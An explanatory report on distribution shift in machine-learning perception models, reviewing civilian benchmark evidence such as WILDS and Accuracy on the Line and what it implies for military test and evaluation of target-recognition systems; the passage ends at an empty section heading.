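# What civilian machine learning shows about distribution shift, and what carries over to military testing

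## Distribution shift and how perception systems are tested

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it processes in use. Software that reads X-rays may perform worse after a hospital replaces its scanner. Software that finds vehicles in drone video may perform worse after the drones move from desert to forest. Civilian researchers have measured many such drops in performance on public data. Armed forces also buy perception systems (software that detects and classifies objects in imagery and radar), but far less evidence about those systems is public, so military testers would benefit from knowing which civilian findings they can rely on.

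### How a model gets its score

Developers build most perception software with supervised learning. They collect images, people attach the right answer (the label) to each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its outputs match the labels well. A classifier gives an image one label, such as "truck". A detector also has to locate the object, usually with a box around it, so it can miss an object, report one that isn't there, or mislabel a real one. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally have no straightforward interpretation. Testers therefore can't inspect the model line by line like an ordinary program and have to run it on examples and count the errors.

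Standard training, which researchers call empirical risk minimisation, looks for the parameters with the lowest average error on the training data. Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, give the quantity as, in slightly simplified notation,

L = (1/n) Σ loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th of n training images, yᵢ is its label, h is the model, and the loss is a penalty for a wrong output. Because L is an average, errors on a rare kind of image add little to it, so the algorithm may leave them uncorrected.

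A low L proves little on its own, since a large model can memorise its training examples. Developers therefore hold some data back. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory for the US Defense Department, describes the usual division. The algorithm fits the parameters on most of the training data. The developer keeps the rest, typically 10 to 20 per cent, as validation data for choosing between versions of the model. A separate set, the test data, is not used until the model is finished, and the error rate on that set is the score. If anyone tunes the model against the test data, those data become training data and the score will overstate the model's performance.

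Let p(x, y) be the probability distribution that generates pairs of image x and label y. If the test pairs are drawn independently from p and played no part in training, the model's error rate on them is an unbiased estimate of its error rate over the whole of p. More test images make the estimate more precise. For a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, the standard error is about one percentage point with 1,000 test images and about a tenth of a point with 100,000. But if the images in use come from a different distribution, p′, the test result is no longer guaranteed to be an unbiased estimate of the error rate in use, however many test images are drawn from p. Brown and colleagues similarly point out that when a test set has too little variety, extra samples reduce the random scatter in the estimate but leave its bias unchanged, and the direction of that bias is unknown.

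Developers commonly shuffle one collection of images and split it into a training set and a test set, so the two sets have the same distribution. Researchers call data from the same source as the training data in-distribution, and data from a different source out-of-distribution. A score from a shuffled split measures in-distribution performance, even if the developer keeps the two sets strictly separate.

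### Three things that can change

The distribution p(x, y) factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

The term p(y|x) is the probability of each label given an image, and p(x|y) is the distribution of images within a given class. The three basic forms of shift differ in what stays fixed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of each label given an input, p(y|x), does not. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists new scanners, different imaging protocols and different patient populations as causes in medicine. For a military case, Brown and colleagues suggest a new sensor with different noise properties. A tank in the new images is still a tank, but accuracy can fall because the model only learned an approximation to p(y|x), which training made good only where there were plenty of images to correct it.

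*Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) distinguishes changes in images caused by different patients from those caused by imaging the same anatomy with a different scanner. It does this with an extra variable, z, for the patient's actual anatomy, which nobody observes directly. In the military version, z is the scene on the ground and x is what the sensor records of it. A tester can study a change of sensor by pointing both sensors at the same vehicles, but to study a change of scene she needs new vehicles and new terrain, which cost more.

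The second form is a change in the class proportions p(y), with p(x|y) fixed. In medicine it is called prevalence shift, and it occurs when a disease becomes more or less common over time or differs in frequency between regions. For a military example, suppose a classifier flags 90 per cent of targets and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other vehicles. In a test set where half the vehicles are targets, about 95 per cent of its alarms are correct. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a target, about 15 per cent are correct, even though the vehicles look the same and the classifier's two error rates have not changed. Better image processing would be the wrong remedy here. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) similarly warns hospitals that a method that offsets a change in image acquisition can fail when the change is in prevalence.

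Concept shift, the third form, is a change in p(y|x), meaning that the same image now has a different correct label. Two hospitals, for example, may follow different labelling policies or define a disease class differently. Suppose a model is trained to label hostile vehicles using images from a war in which only the enemy drove a certain tank. If both sides drive that tank in the next war, many of the old labels would be wrong for identical images. If nothing in the images distinguishes one side's tanks from the other's, no model can tell them apart from the images alone.

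These forms are harder to separate in practice than in theory. By Bayes' rule, a change in p(y) with p(x|y) fixed will normally alter p(x) and p(y|x) too, and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), a source for all three definitions, calls the difference between the first two subtle. Real events are even harder to classify. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists the arrival of a new pandemic disease as covariate shift because the patients change, but surely the class proportions change as well. The usual definition of concept shift compares p(y|x) in two datasets at the same x, so it can't be applied when the datasets have no inputs in common, as with photographs and radar images. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) offers a replacement that compares pairs of different inputs. An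 army that moves a system to a new theatre should probably expect all three changes together.

### New domains and new proportions

A second way to describe shift starts from where the data come from. A domain is one source of data with its own character, such as a hospital, a camera, a region or a theatre of operations. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a public benchmark of ten datasets, write both distributions as mixtures over a single list of domains:

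P_train = Σ q_train(d) P_d

P_test = Σ q_test(d) P_d

The sums run over the domains d. P_d is the distribution of images and labels inside domain d, and the weight q(d) is the share of the data that comes from d. Only the weights differ between the two lines.

In domain generalisation, none of the test domains appear in training, so q_train(d) is zero wherever q_test(d) is above zero. For example, a developer trains a tumour detector on tissue slides from some hospitals and tests it on slides from another. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also appears in training, but the proportions differ. Koh and colleagues usually measure average error on the test domains for domain generalisation, and error on the worst domain for subpopulation shift. Some problems combine the two, as in their satellite dataset, where the test images come from the same regions as the training images but from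 later years, which are new domains.

A tester can use existing scores to calculate how a new mix of familiar conditions will affect accuracy, but not how an unfamiliar condition will. Suppose a vehicle detector is right 95 per cent of the time in desert and 60 per cent in forest, and the training and test data are nine-tenths desert. Its overall score is 91.5 per cent. If the proportions are reversed, the score falls to 63.5 per cent, with no change to the model. A tester who had kept the two scores separate could have calculated this drop beforehand, provided that desert and forest each still looked as they did in the test. If the detector is then used in a city, the tester needs an accuracy figure for city images, which she doesn't have and can't get by reweighting the desert and forest figures.

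### Military sensors, builders and testers

Military perception systems work with several kinds of imagery. Drone video shows the ground obliquely and from changing heights, with small objects that move. Satellites cover much larger areas from far above, but cloud blocks their ordinary cameras. Infrared cameras record heat, so a vehicle with a warm engine can stand out at night and fade into sun-heated ground in the afternoon. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from radar echoes collected as its platform moves, and it works at night and through cloud. A SAR image looks little like a photograph. Metal edges and corners appear as bright points, and their pattern changes with the viewing angle. Software that detects and classifies military objects in such data is called automatic target recognition.

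Brown and colleagues distinguish between the people who build a model, those who evaluate it and those who operate it. The developer is often a defence contractor, a government laboratory or a team inside the government. The evaluator is usually a government team or an independent outside body, and the operator is the service member in the field. Commercial firms are closely involved. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) reports that US Central Command has used Palantir's Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise targets, though the model in that account was a language model. The developer wants a system that works, but also has a strong motive to meet the evaluator's criteria. If the criterion is accuracy on a test set the developer already knows, a model that has memorised the set can score higher than a better one.

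The US divides military testing into two kinds, defined in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In developmental testing, contractors and government testers look for design faults before initial production or deployment. In operational testing, the government determines whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions before full-rate production or deployment. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, adds that the people operating the system in an operational test should be representative of its eventual users.

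Developmental testers can reasonably use data from the same source as the training data, since one of their aims is to check whether the model learned what its developers intended. But operational testers need to know whether the model works in the conditions where it will be used, and they can't learn that from such data alone. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) therefore requires an independent test dataset that developers never see.

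Dividing testing into two phases suits aircraft better than models. An aircraft passes one phase and enters the next, but developers retrain a model as conditions change, and each retrained version is strictly a new model that has not yet been scored. The National Academies committee found no clear line between the two phases for AI, and said that deployed models are certain to encounter conditions absent from their training data. One contractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon computer-vision programme, had cut the time to evaluate vendors' models against withheld test sets from months to hours, but the committee noted that such tools still checked a model's accuracy in isolation.

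The Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational testing and approves the operational test plans of major programmes. The staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that some of those programmes had finished testing and others had merged or ended, and that the auditors described a risk but did not identify a faulty system that had reached troops. Still, someone has to insist on test data from a new source, and the office now has fewer people to do it.

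### When a civilian finding carries over

A result from hospitals is evidence about drones only if the conditions that produced it also hold for drones. Some claims depend on almost no such conditions. For example, it follows from the argument about p and p′ that an in-distribution score guarantees nothing about performance on data from another source, and this is as true of radar as of X-rays. A claim about the size of an effect, such as that accuracy usually drops by ten points at a new site, depends on many more conditions, as does a claim that a remedy works. Civilian studies that support these two kinds of claims tend to rely on four conditions, often without stating them.

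Natural shifts, such as fog on a road, can be large, but nobody aims them at the model's errors, so past shifts are a reasonable guide to future ones. An opponent who gains from those errors has every reason to look for them, and can also create a domain that nobody had listed when the test took place.

**Researchers have sampled many domains.** A forecast for a new site depends on how much earlier sites differed from each other, and thousands of extra images from one site reveal little about that. Civilian research does not always meet this condition either. Koh and colleagues' wildlife data come from 323 cameras, but their tumour data come from only five hospitals.

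**Labels are available in civilian settings.** To count errors, someone has to know the right answers. A hospital can compare a model's output with a later biopsy, and a car company can pay people to annotate recorded drives. Behind enemy lines, there may be no one who can approach a vehicle to check whether the system identified it correctly.

Koh and colleagues published their data and code, so a sceptic can rerun the experiments and find any mistakes. Outsiders cannot do this when a military test is secret, and readers may have to trust the people who ran it.

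Military systems will differ in how many of the four conditions they satisfy. A system that a navy uses in peacetime to count merchant ships in commercial satellite images may come close to satisfying all of them. A radar classifier that searches for missile launchers, whose crews are trying to hide them, may satisfy none.

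## Measuring how much accuracy a shift costs

Suppose a vehicle classifier is right 90 per cent of the time on the developer's own test images and 70 per cent of the time on images from a new theatre. Distribution shift may not account for all 20 points, because the new images may also be harder, with smaller vehicles or more haze, so that even a model trained in that theatre would get fewer of them right. Local training images can recover only the points lost by training on the wrong data, so a tester has to know how many points that is. Koh and colleagues had to solve this problem when they built the WILDS benchmark, and their method is probably more useful to a military tester than any single score in it.

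### The ten datasets

Most earlier benchmarks used artificial shifts, such as adding noise to photographs, recolouring handwritten digits, or training a model on cartoons and testing it on photographs. These experiments isolate one change at a time, but success in them does not reliably predict success on natural shifts. Koh and colleagues cite models that withstand image corruption but still do badly on a new dataset, and a method that improved performance on a standard photo benchmark but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

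They therefore worked with specialists in each field to find data in which the shift had arisen naturally, and applied three criteria. Standard training had to produce a model that did much worse out-of-distribution than in-distribution. The split and the metric had to resemble a real use. Finally, a solution had to be possible in principle, so the training data had to come from several domains, with each example labeled by domain. An algorithm might then learn what varies between domains and what doesn't.

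Six of the ten datasets consist of images. In iWildCam, a model names the animal in photographs from motion-triggered cameras, and the test photographs come from cameras that supplied no training data. In Camelyon17, the model checks small patches of lymph-node tissue for tumours, with three hospitals for training and others for testing. In GlobalWheat, the only detection task, the model draws boxes around wheat heads in overhead pictures of fields, and the test pictures come from countries absent from training. Two datasets use satellite images, and one uses microscope images of cells. The remaining four contain molecules, online comments, product reviews and program code.

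### Separating shift from harder data

Write A(P→Q) for the accuracy of a model trained on data from P and tested on data from Q. Developers usually report A(train→train) − A(train→test), the home score minus the score abroad. Adding and subtracting A(test→test) splits that difference in two:

A(train→train) − A(train→test) = [A(train→train) − A(test→test)] + [A(test→test) − A(train→test)]

In the first bracket, each model is tested on the same kind of data it was trained on, so the difference measures how much harder the new data are. The second bracket is the shift gap, where the test data stay the same and only the training data change.

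To continue the invented example, suppose the developer trains another model on a mixture of old and new images, and it scores 78 per cent in the new theatre. The test images haven't changed, so the 8 points between 70 and 78 are due to shift. The other 12 points are still missing after training on images from the theatre, so they are due to harder data. A buyer who pays for local training images should expect about 78 per cent, not 90. A higher score would take a better sensor or model.

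Koh and colleagues describe five ways to obtain the in-distribution score. The most direct is test-to-test, which uses A(test→test) exactly as in the formula. A fair comparison requires as many labelled training examples from the new domain as the original model had from the old ones, and they could not meet this requirement for any of the ten datasets.

The invented example uses their substitute, mixed-to-test. They swap part of the training data for examples from the test domains, keep the total size about the same, and score the model on the remaining test examples. The test distribution stays fixed, so harder data can't inflate the gap. But the method can understate the gap, because one model has to perform well in both places. A model trained only for the new theatre might have scored 80 there, which would make the gap 10 points. The method also uses up labelled images that a tester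 could have tested on, and she may have few from a new theatre.

Train-to-train is the ordinary score on held-out data from the training domains. It needs no training data from the new domain, but it doesn't control for differences in difficulty between domains. This matters a lot when the test consists of one hospital or one military theatre. It matters less when hundreds of domains, such as cameras, are assigned to training or test at random, because both sets then get roughly equal numbers of hard ones.

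For groups too small to train on separately, the team compared the average score with the score on the worst group. This has the same weakness as train-to-train, since the model may do badly on a group because its examples are intrinsically hard. For the molecules, the team shuffled all the data and split it again at random, to stay consistent with earlier work. This also changes the test data.

### The measured gaps

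The scores below are all for standard training, and higher is better.

| Dataset and task | What changes | Metric | Comparison | In → out of distribution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam: animal species | camera | macro F1 | train-to-train | 47.0 → 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17: tumour tissue | hospital | average accuracy | train-to-train | 93.2 → 70.3 | 22.9 |
| RxRx1: genetic treatment of cells | laboratory batch | average accuracy | mixed-to-test | 39.8 → 29.9 | 9.9 |
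| OGB-MolPCBA: properties of molecules | molecular structure | average precision | random split | 34.4 → 27.2 | 7.2 |
| GlobalWheat: wheat heads | country | average accuracy per imaging session | mixed-to-test | 63.3 → 49.6 | 13.7 |
| CivilComments: toxic comments | demographic group mentioned | worst-group accuracy | average | 92.2 → 56.0 | 36.2 |
| FMoW: building and land use | year and region | worst-region accuracy | mixed-to-test | 48.6 → 32.3 | 16.3 |
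| PovertyMap: household wealth | country, urban or rural | lower of urban and rural correlations | mixed-to-test | 0.60 → 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Amazon: star ratings | reviewer | 10th-percentile accuracy | average | 71.9 → 53.8 | 18.1 |
| Py150: code completion | code repository | accuracy on class and method names | train-to-train | 75.4 → 67.9 | 7.5 |

The figures in the last column can't be meaningfully averaged because they use different metrics. Macro F1 combines missed animals and false identifications into one score per species and weights every species equally, so a rare cat counts as much as a common deer. The iWildCam model's 31 is a macro F1 score, not the percentage of photographs it got right. The PovertyMap figures are correlations between predicted and surveyed wealth.

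Only four rows use the mixed-to-test comparison, which comes close to the shift gap in the formula. The comparison matters for wheat, for example, because wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and a detector will have more trouble with crowded heads wherever it was trained. The Camelyon17 figure lacks that control, so some of its 22.9 points may reflect harder slides. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) includes a rerun of the Camelyon17 baseline, in which the model scored 96.6 per cent on new patches from the training hospitals. The same model scored 78.7 per cent at one unseen hospital and 67.3 per cent at another, drops of about 18 and 29 points. Scores at a single new hospital also vary widely between training runs.

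A smaller bias in the opposite direction makes the published gaps slightly too small, by Koh and colleagues' account. They chose their training settings on a validation set from other unfamiliar domains, which favours the out-of-distribution score.

### Satellite images across years and regions

The dataset closest to military work is FMoW, short for Functional Map of the World. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded the original collection of over a million satellite images from more than 200 countries. The model classifies the building or land in each colour image by its use, choosing from 62 categories such as shopping mall or road bridge. An analyst looking for barracks and depots has a similar job, although military sites may be camouflaged.

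Koh and colleagues trained on 76,863 images from before 2013, then tested on 11,327 images from the same years and 22,108 from 2016 onwards. Every set covers all five regions of the world, but no test location appears in the training data. Average accuracy fell from 59.7 per cent on the earlier test images to 53.0 per cent on the later ones, and to 48.1 per cent on those from 2017, the last year of the test. The regional scores are much less reassuring than this drop in the average, which an official might well have accepted on its own.

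| Region | Accuracy before 2013 | Accuracy from 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 | −36.8 |
| Oceania | 69.9 | 59.1 | −10.8 |
| Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 | −5.7 |
| Asia | 58.9 | 55.4 | −3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4 | 55.6 | −2.8 |

On the older images, accuracy for Africa was the second highest of the five regions. A tester with only those images would have had no reason to worry about Africa. Reweighting the older scores could not have predicted the collapse in accuracy either, because any weighted average of them falls between 58 and 70 per cent.

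To find out how much of the drop in accuracy came from shift, the team replaced half the training images with later ones and kept the total constant. On the same later test images, accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3 to 48.6 per cent, and average accuracy from 53.0 to 57.4 per cent. On images from before 2013, the worst region had scored 58.3 per cent. Shift therefore accounts for 16.3 points of the 26-point drop in the worst-region score, and the other 9.7 remain even with up-to-date training data.

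A shortage of training images doesn't by itself explain why accuracy fell so much more in Africa than in the other regions, because Oceania had even fewer images and a far smaller drop. The team found a gradual decline rather than a sharp break when the WorldView-3 satellite sensor came online in 2014, which counts against new equipment as the cause. African images have very different class proportions, with far fewer recreational facilities and many more single homes, and the team thinks this explains part of the drop. They saw no comparably large change in class proportions between the earlier and later years, but that check covered the whole dataset, where Africa contributes few images, so it could have missed a change within Africa. The team also suggests that buildings in Africa changed faster over the period, while Oceania looks more like the data-rich regions, which is plausible but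 which they didn't test.

*OT on the Map* (2026) treats continents such as Africa as too varied to serve as domains in FMoW. It uses countries or regions of similar size instead, keeping the 25 with the most training images. Finer domains would help a military tester, who cares about one theatre rather than a whole continent. But this selection leaves out the countries with the fewest images, and a force may well be sent to one of them.

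Two shifts also compound in PovertyMap. When the model moved to unseen countries, its overall correlation with surveyed wealth fell by only 0.04, from 0.82 to 0.78, but the lower of its urban and rural correlations fell by 0.12. Shifts don't always compound this way. In the Amazon reviews, differences between groups were about the same with new reviewers as with familiar ones. Still, a test plan that varies the season in one trial and the region in another could miss a failure that occurs only when both change.

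### Training methods that use domain labels

Every WILDS training set records the domain of each example, so an algorithm can use these labels to search for patterns that hold in every domain. Koh and colleagues compared three such algorithms with standard training.

CORAL adds a penalty when the model's internal features have different means or covariances in different domains. If the features of a tissue patch look statistically alike whichever hospital supplied it, the hope is that the classifier will ignore the hospital's staining. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) adds a penalty when the best linear classifier on top of those features differs from one domain to another. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) changes the objective itself. If L_d is the average loss on domain d, standard training minimises a weighted average of the L_d, while Group DRO minimises the largest of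 them:

min over h of max over d of L_d(h)

Algorithms designed for distribution shift scored higher than standard training in four of the 28 comparisons the team reported. Three were on CivilComments, where the groups at risk were present in training but rare. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy there from 56.0 to 70.0 per cent, still far below the 92.2 per cent average. CORAL and IRM also improved on standard training, but only because the team's code gave the rare group extra weight. The fourth was CORAL on iWildCam, which scored 32.8 against 31.0 for standard training.

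Elsewhere the algorithms made little difference or reduced accuracy. On the microscope images, IRM scored 8.2 per cent, against 29.9 for standard training. On FMoW, the three algorithms scored between 30.0 and 31.7 per cent in the worst region, against 32.3 for standard training. On most datasets, the best strength the team found for the CORAL and IRM penalties was the lowest they tried, which is close to having no penalty.

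CORAL was designed for cases where unlabelled images from the new domain are available, and Group DRO for changes in the proportions of known conditions, where it did work. A military buyer could reasonably expect Group DRO to help with a rare but known condition, such as snow in a mostly summer dataset. These results give no reason to pay extra for any of the three methods for a theatre with no images in the training data.

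### What newer models and methods score

Another route is to start with a large pretrained model such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on a very large and varied set of captioned images. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with a text description of each class. A developer can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on the task at hand. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) gives results for a mid-sized CLIP model on two WILDS datasets. The first row below repeats the 2021 baseline from Koh and colleagues.

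| Model and training | iWildCam, familiar cameras | iWildCam, new cameras | FMoW average, before 2013 | FMoW worst region, from 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 baseline | 47.0 | 31.0 | 59.7 | 32.3 |
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 8.7 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| CLIP, standard fine-tuning | 47.2 | 35.6 | 68.6 | 40.2 |
| CLIP, CaRot | 40.6 | 29.2 | 51.9 | 26.8 |
| CLIP, simple penalty on change | 48.1 | 34.7 | 69.2 | 42.8 |
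| CLIP, SAE-FT | 49.6 | 38.1 | 69.2 | 42.8 |

Pretraining helped on both datasets. On iWildCam, CLIP with standard fine-tuning did no better than the old baseline on familiar cameras but gained almost five points on new ones, so the gap shrank from 16.0 to 11.6. On FMoW, it gained about nine points on the old years' average and eight in the later years' worst region. It therefore seems to be a better model on both old and new FMoW data, with no sign that it is less sensitive to shift. The two FMoW columns use different metrics, so the difference between them is not a shift gap. Without fine-tuning, CLIP was close to useless on both tasks, which suggests that broad pretraining does not remove the need for labelled examples.

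The specialised methods added less. SAE-FT, the method Morelli and colleagues propose, breaks CLIP's internal representation of an image into recognisable features and penalises fine-tuning for switching on features that were inactive before. On FMoW it only equalled a simple penalty on any change to the representation. On iWildCam it scored 38.1 against 37.1 for the best rival, a lead within the variation between its own training runs. CaRot shows that gains on one dataset may not carry over to another. On variants of ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, it averaged 63.7 per cent against 59.1 for standard fine-tuning, but on FMoW's worst region it was 13 points worse. Morelli and colleagues took most of the rival scores from an earlier paper, so differences in tuning may account for some of that gap.

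The best CLIP score in FMoW's worst region, 42.8 per cent, is also lower than the 48.6 per cent that Koh and colleagues got by training their much older model on images from the right years. Five years of better models and training methods had improved accuracy less than up-to-date data did. A buyer needn't choose between a newer model and newer data, since CLIP with up-to-date data would presumably beat both scores, but the comparison suggests spending on the data first.

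Some newer methods give up the search for patterns that hold everywhere. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, argue that the right rule for reading an image may itself differ between places. Their method trains a separate classifier for each training domain and stores a summary of what that domain's images look like. When it meets a new domain, it summarises a batch of unlabelled images, finds the K most similar training domains, and combines their classifiers with weights

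w_e = exp(−d_e/τ) / Σ exp(−d_j/τ)

where d_e is the distance between the new domain and training domain e, the sum runs over the K neighbours, and τ controls how quickly influence fades with distance. An army could probably meet the need for unlabelled images, since a few reconnaissance flights would supply them. The method also assumes that places which look alike call for similar rules, and FMoW's Oceania and Africa are a reminder that someone has to check.

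Jiang and colleagues report gains in overall accuracy and in accuracy averaged over groups, on FMoW and on a version of iWildCam with grouped locations. Either average could hide a collapse in one region. *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (2025) reports worst-group results and claims the best one on all four of its datasets, including FMoW and PovertyMap. However, each of these results comes from one of several versions of the proposed framework, and testing several versions makes it more likely that one will score best by chance.

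### Change over time

FMoW's gradual decline raises the question of how long a test result stays valid. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark for studying this. It has six tasks on five datasets: guessing a student's gender from American yearbook portraits, classifying land use in FMoW, predicting death in hospital from patient records, predicting readmission from the same records, sorting news headlines into categories, and sorting research papers into categories by their titles. In the yearbook task, the model trains on portraits from before 1970 and is tested on later ones, in which hairstyles and clothes are different.

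Wild-Time scores models in two ways. The first trains them on data from before a certain date and tests them on data from after it. The second imitates a system whose developers keep updating it. It averages R_ij, the accuracy at time j of a model last trained at time i, over the next K periods and then over all starting times. It also records the worst accuracy in the K periods. The second method suits military software better because commanders need to know how long they can trust each retrained version.

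Under both protocols, performance dropped by 20 per cent on average from familiar to later periods. Yao and colleagues also tried 13 existing training approaches, including versions of CORAL, IRM and Group DRO that treat overlapping windows of time as domains, and none closed the gap. The 20 per cent may partly reflect later records being harder to classify, because the in-distribution score comes from held-out examples from the training years (a train-to-train comparison). The figure also doesn't describe data in general, because Yao and colleagues, too, admitted only datasets with a substantial drop. They required that drop to be gradual and excluded sudden changes, so the figure is of little use for estimating the drop in the first week of a war.

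### The datasets that were left out

The main objection to WILDS as evidence is that it includes only datasets on which accuracy fell, so a drop on all ten was guaranteed. The ten gaps show that natural shift can seriously reduce accuracy in many kinds of data, but not how often it does. The typical WILDS gap therefore isn't a reliable forecast for a new radar or drone.

At the other extreme, WILDS also leaves out shifts that no algorithm could be expected to handle from the training data, such as an abrupt change in how a hospital carries out a procedure, because its criteria required a solution to be possible in principle. A military system that meets a completely new kind of target may face such a shift. The selection of datasets does little to excuse the failure of CORAL, IRM and Group DRO, since choosing datasets on which standard training does badly should, if anything, have given these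 alternatives an advantage.

Koh and colleagues helpfully published the cases they rejected. Among these, several changes of period, product category or user in Amazon and Yelp reviews caused only modest drops in accuracy, and in a driving dataset, a model trained in New York to list the objects in each scene did almost as well in California. These cases show that a change of domain can be nearly harmless, but they are too few and too haphazardly chosen to establish how often this happens.

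The most instructive rejected dataset holds records of pedestrians whom New York police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. The team opposes the stop-and-frisk policy and used the data only as a realistic case. Their model predicted whether a person had a weapon from 29 facts observable before the stop. They set its threshold to catch 60 per cent of all weapons. At that threshold, 36.2 per cent of the white pedestrians it flagged were armed, compared with 13.5 per cent of the Black pedestrians it flagged and 7.5 per cent of the people it flagged in the Bronx.

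Disparities like these look like a textbook subpopulation shift, which is usually treated by adding training data from the groups that fare worst, but training on those groups alone barely changed the results. With the training set kept the same size, training on Black pedestrians alone moved their figure from 13.5 to 13.1 per cent, and training on the Bronx alone moved its figure from 7.5 to 7.4. The shift gap was therefore close to zero. Black and Hispanic pedestrians made up more than 90 per cent of the stops, so the first model already had plenty of examples. The team suspects that the records for some groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing, and that a model would need different information about each stop to do better. A tester who finds a detector weak at night could run the same check before ordering thousands more night images, by training on night images alone and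 seeing whether the score moves.

Another rejected dataset gives a real example to set beside the invented 90, 78 and 70. The task is to predict where certain proteins attach to DNA in a type of cell that was absent from training. For the protein MAX, a model scored 68.3 in average precision on familiar cell types and 45.0 on liver cells, a drop of 23.3 points. A model trained on liver cells scored 57.6 on them. The shift therefore accounts for 12.6 points of the drop, and harder data for the other 10.7. This is consistent with the liver samples coming from a human donor and being noisier than the laboratory cell lines. The team didn't want to base a benchmark on one cell type, so they tested on each type in turn. The average drop for MAX was then 5.3 points, which was not significant.

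For a second protein, JUND, the usual comparison erred in the opposite direction, understating the loss. Over the same kind of rotation, the score fell from 54.1 on familiar cell types to 42.9 on new ones, an apparent loss of 11.2 points. But models trained on the test cell type itself averaged 62.4, so the shift gap was 19.5 points. The score on familiar cell types had been low because a single model did not fit several cell types well at once. A developer whose single detector has to cover desert, forest and city could have the same problem, and a small drop in a new theatre would then not prove that local training data would help little.

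## Predicting accuracy under shift from ordinary test scores

A military tester usually has plenty of labelled images from the developer's sources and few or none from the place where the system will work. The ordinary test score is the easiest evidence for her to get, and civilian research gives her some reason to use it. Across many kinds of shift, models with higher ordinary scores also score higher on the new data. Ordinary scores predict how models will rank much better than they predict any one model's accuracy, and the relation fails under some conditions that armies should expect to meet.

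### A line through many models

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 trained models. For each pair of datasets, they trained many models on the first, varying the architecture, the amount of training data, the random seed and the optimisation algorithm. They scored every model on held-out images from the first dataset and on images from the second. They plotted each model as a point, with its ordinary accuracy on the horizontal axis and its accuracy under shift on the vertical axis.

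Before plotting, they put both accuracies on a probit scale:

z = Φ⁻¹(accuracy)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Its inverse converts an accuracy of 50 per cent to 0, 84 per cent to about 1, and 97.7 per cent to about 2. This scale stretches the region near 100 per cent, where a model has little room left to improve. The points often fall close to a straight line on this scale. R² in the table is the share of the variation in the shifted scores that the line accounts for.

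| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a remake of the test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | CIFAR-10.2, a remake of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same test photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| FMoW satellite images | later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| YCB-Objects, rendered objects | changed lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
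| iWildCam, pretrained models | new cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | new cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

ImageNet-V2 represents a very mild shift. Its makers collected new photographs and followed the original procedure as closely as they could, yet small differences in the process still changed the models' accuracy substantially. A tester who orders a second test set "just like the first" should therefore expect different scores from it. The ranking of the models, however, stayed almost the same.

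To see what such a line implies, take an invented one:

z_out = 0.9 z_in − 0.5

A model with 90 per cent accuracy on the original test data has z_in = 1.28, which gives z_out = 0.65, or about 74 per cent accuracy on the shifted data. A model with 95 per cent accuracy on the original data reaches about 84 per cent, so a five-point gap between the two models grows to more than nine points under shift. On this line, a model needs about 97.6 per cent accuracy on the original data to reach 90 per cent on the shifted data, so a score of 90 per cent in the laboratory doesn't show that a model meets a requirement of 90 per cent in the field.

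Miller and colleagues offer a toy explanation. Suppose there are two classes, and the images of each form a round cloud in a space with many dimensions. The centres of the clouds are +μ and −μ, and their spread is σ. A classifier that draws a flat boundary has a direction θ, of length 1, and its probit score is θ·μ/σ. Now let the shift multiply μ by α, multiply the spread by γ, and push the centres a distance β along some direction Δ. The new score is

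z_out = (α/γ) z_in + (β/γσ) θ·Δ

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given θ, so the last term nearly vanishes and all the classifiers fall near a line with slope α/γ. Real images are not round clouds, and this toy example has no intercept, but it shows that the line depends on the shift being unrelated to the particular models under test. If someone picks Δ with knowledge of θ, the last term can be large and differ from model to model.

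### What a tester can do with it

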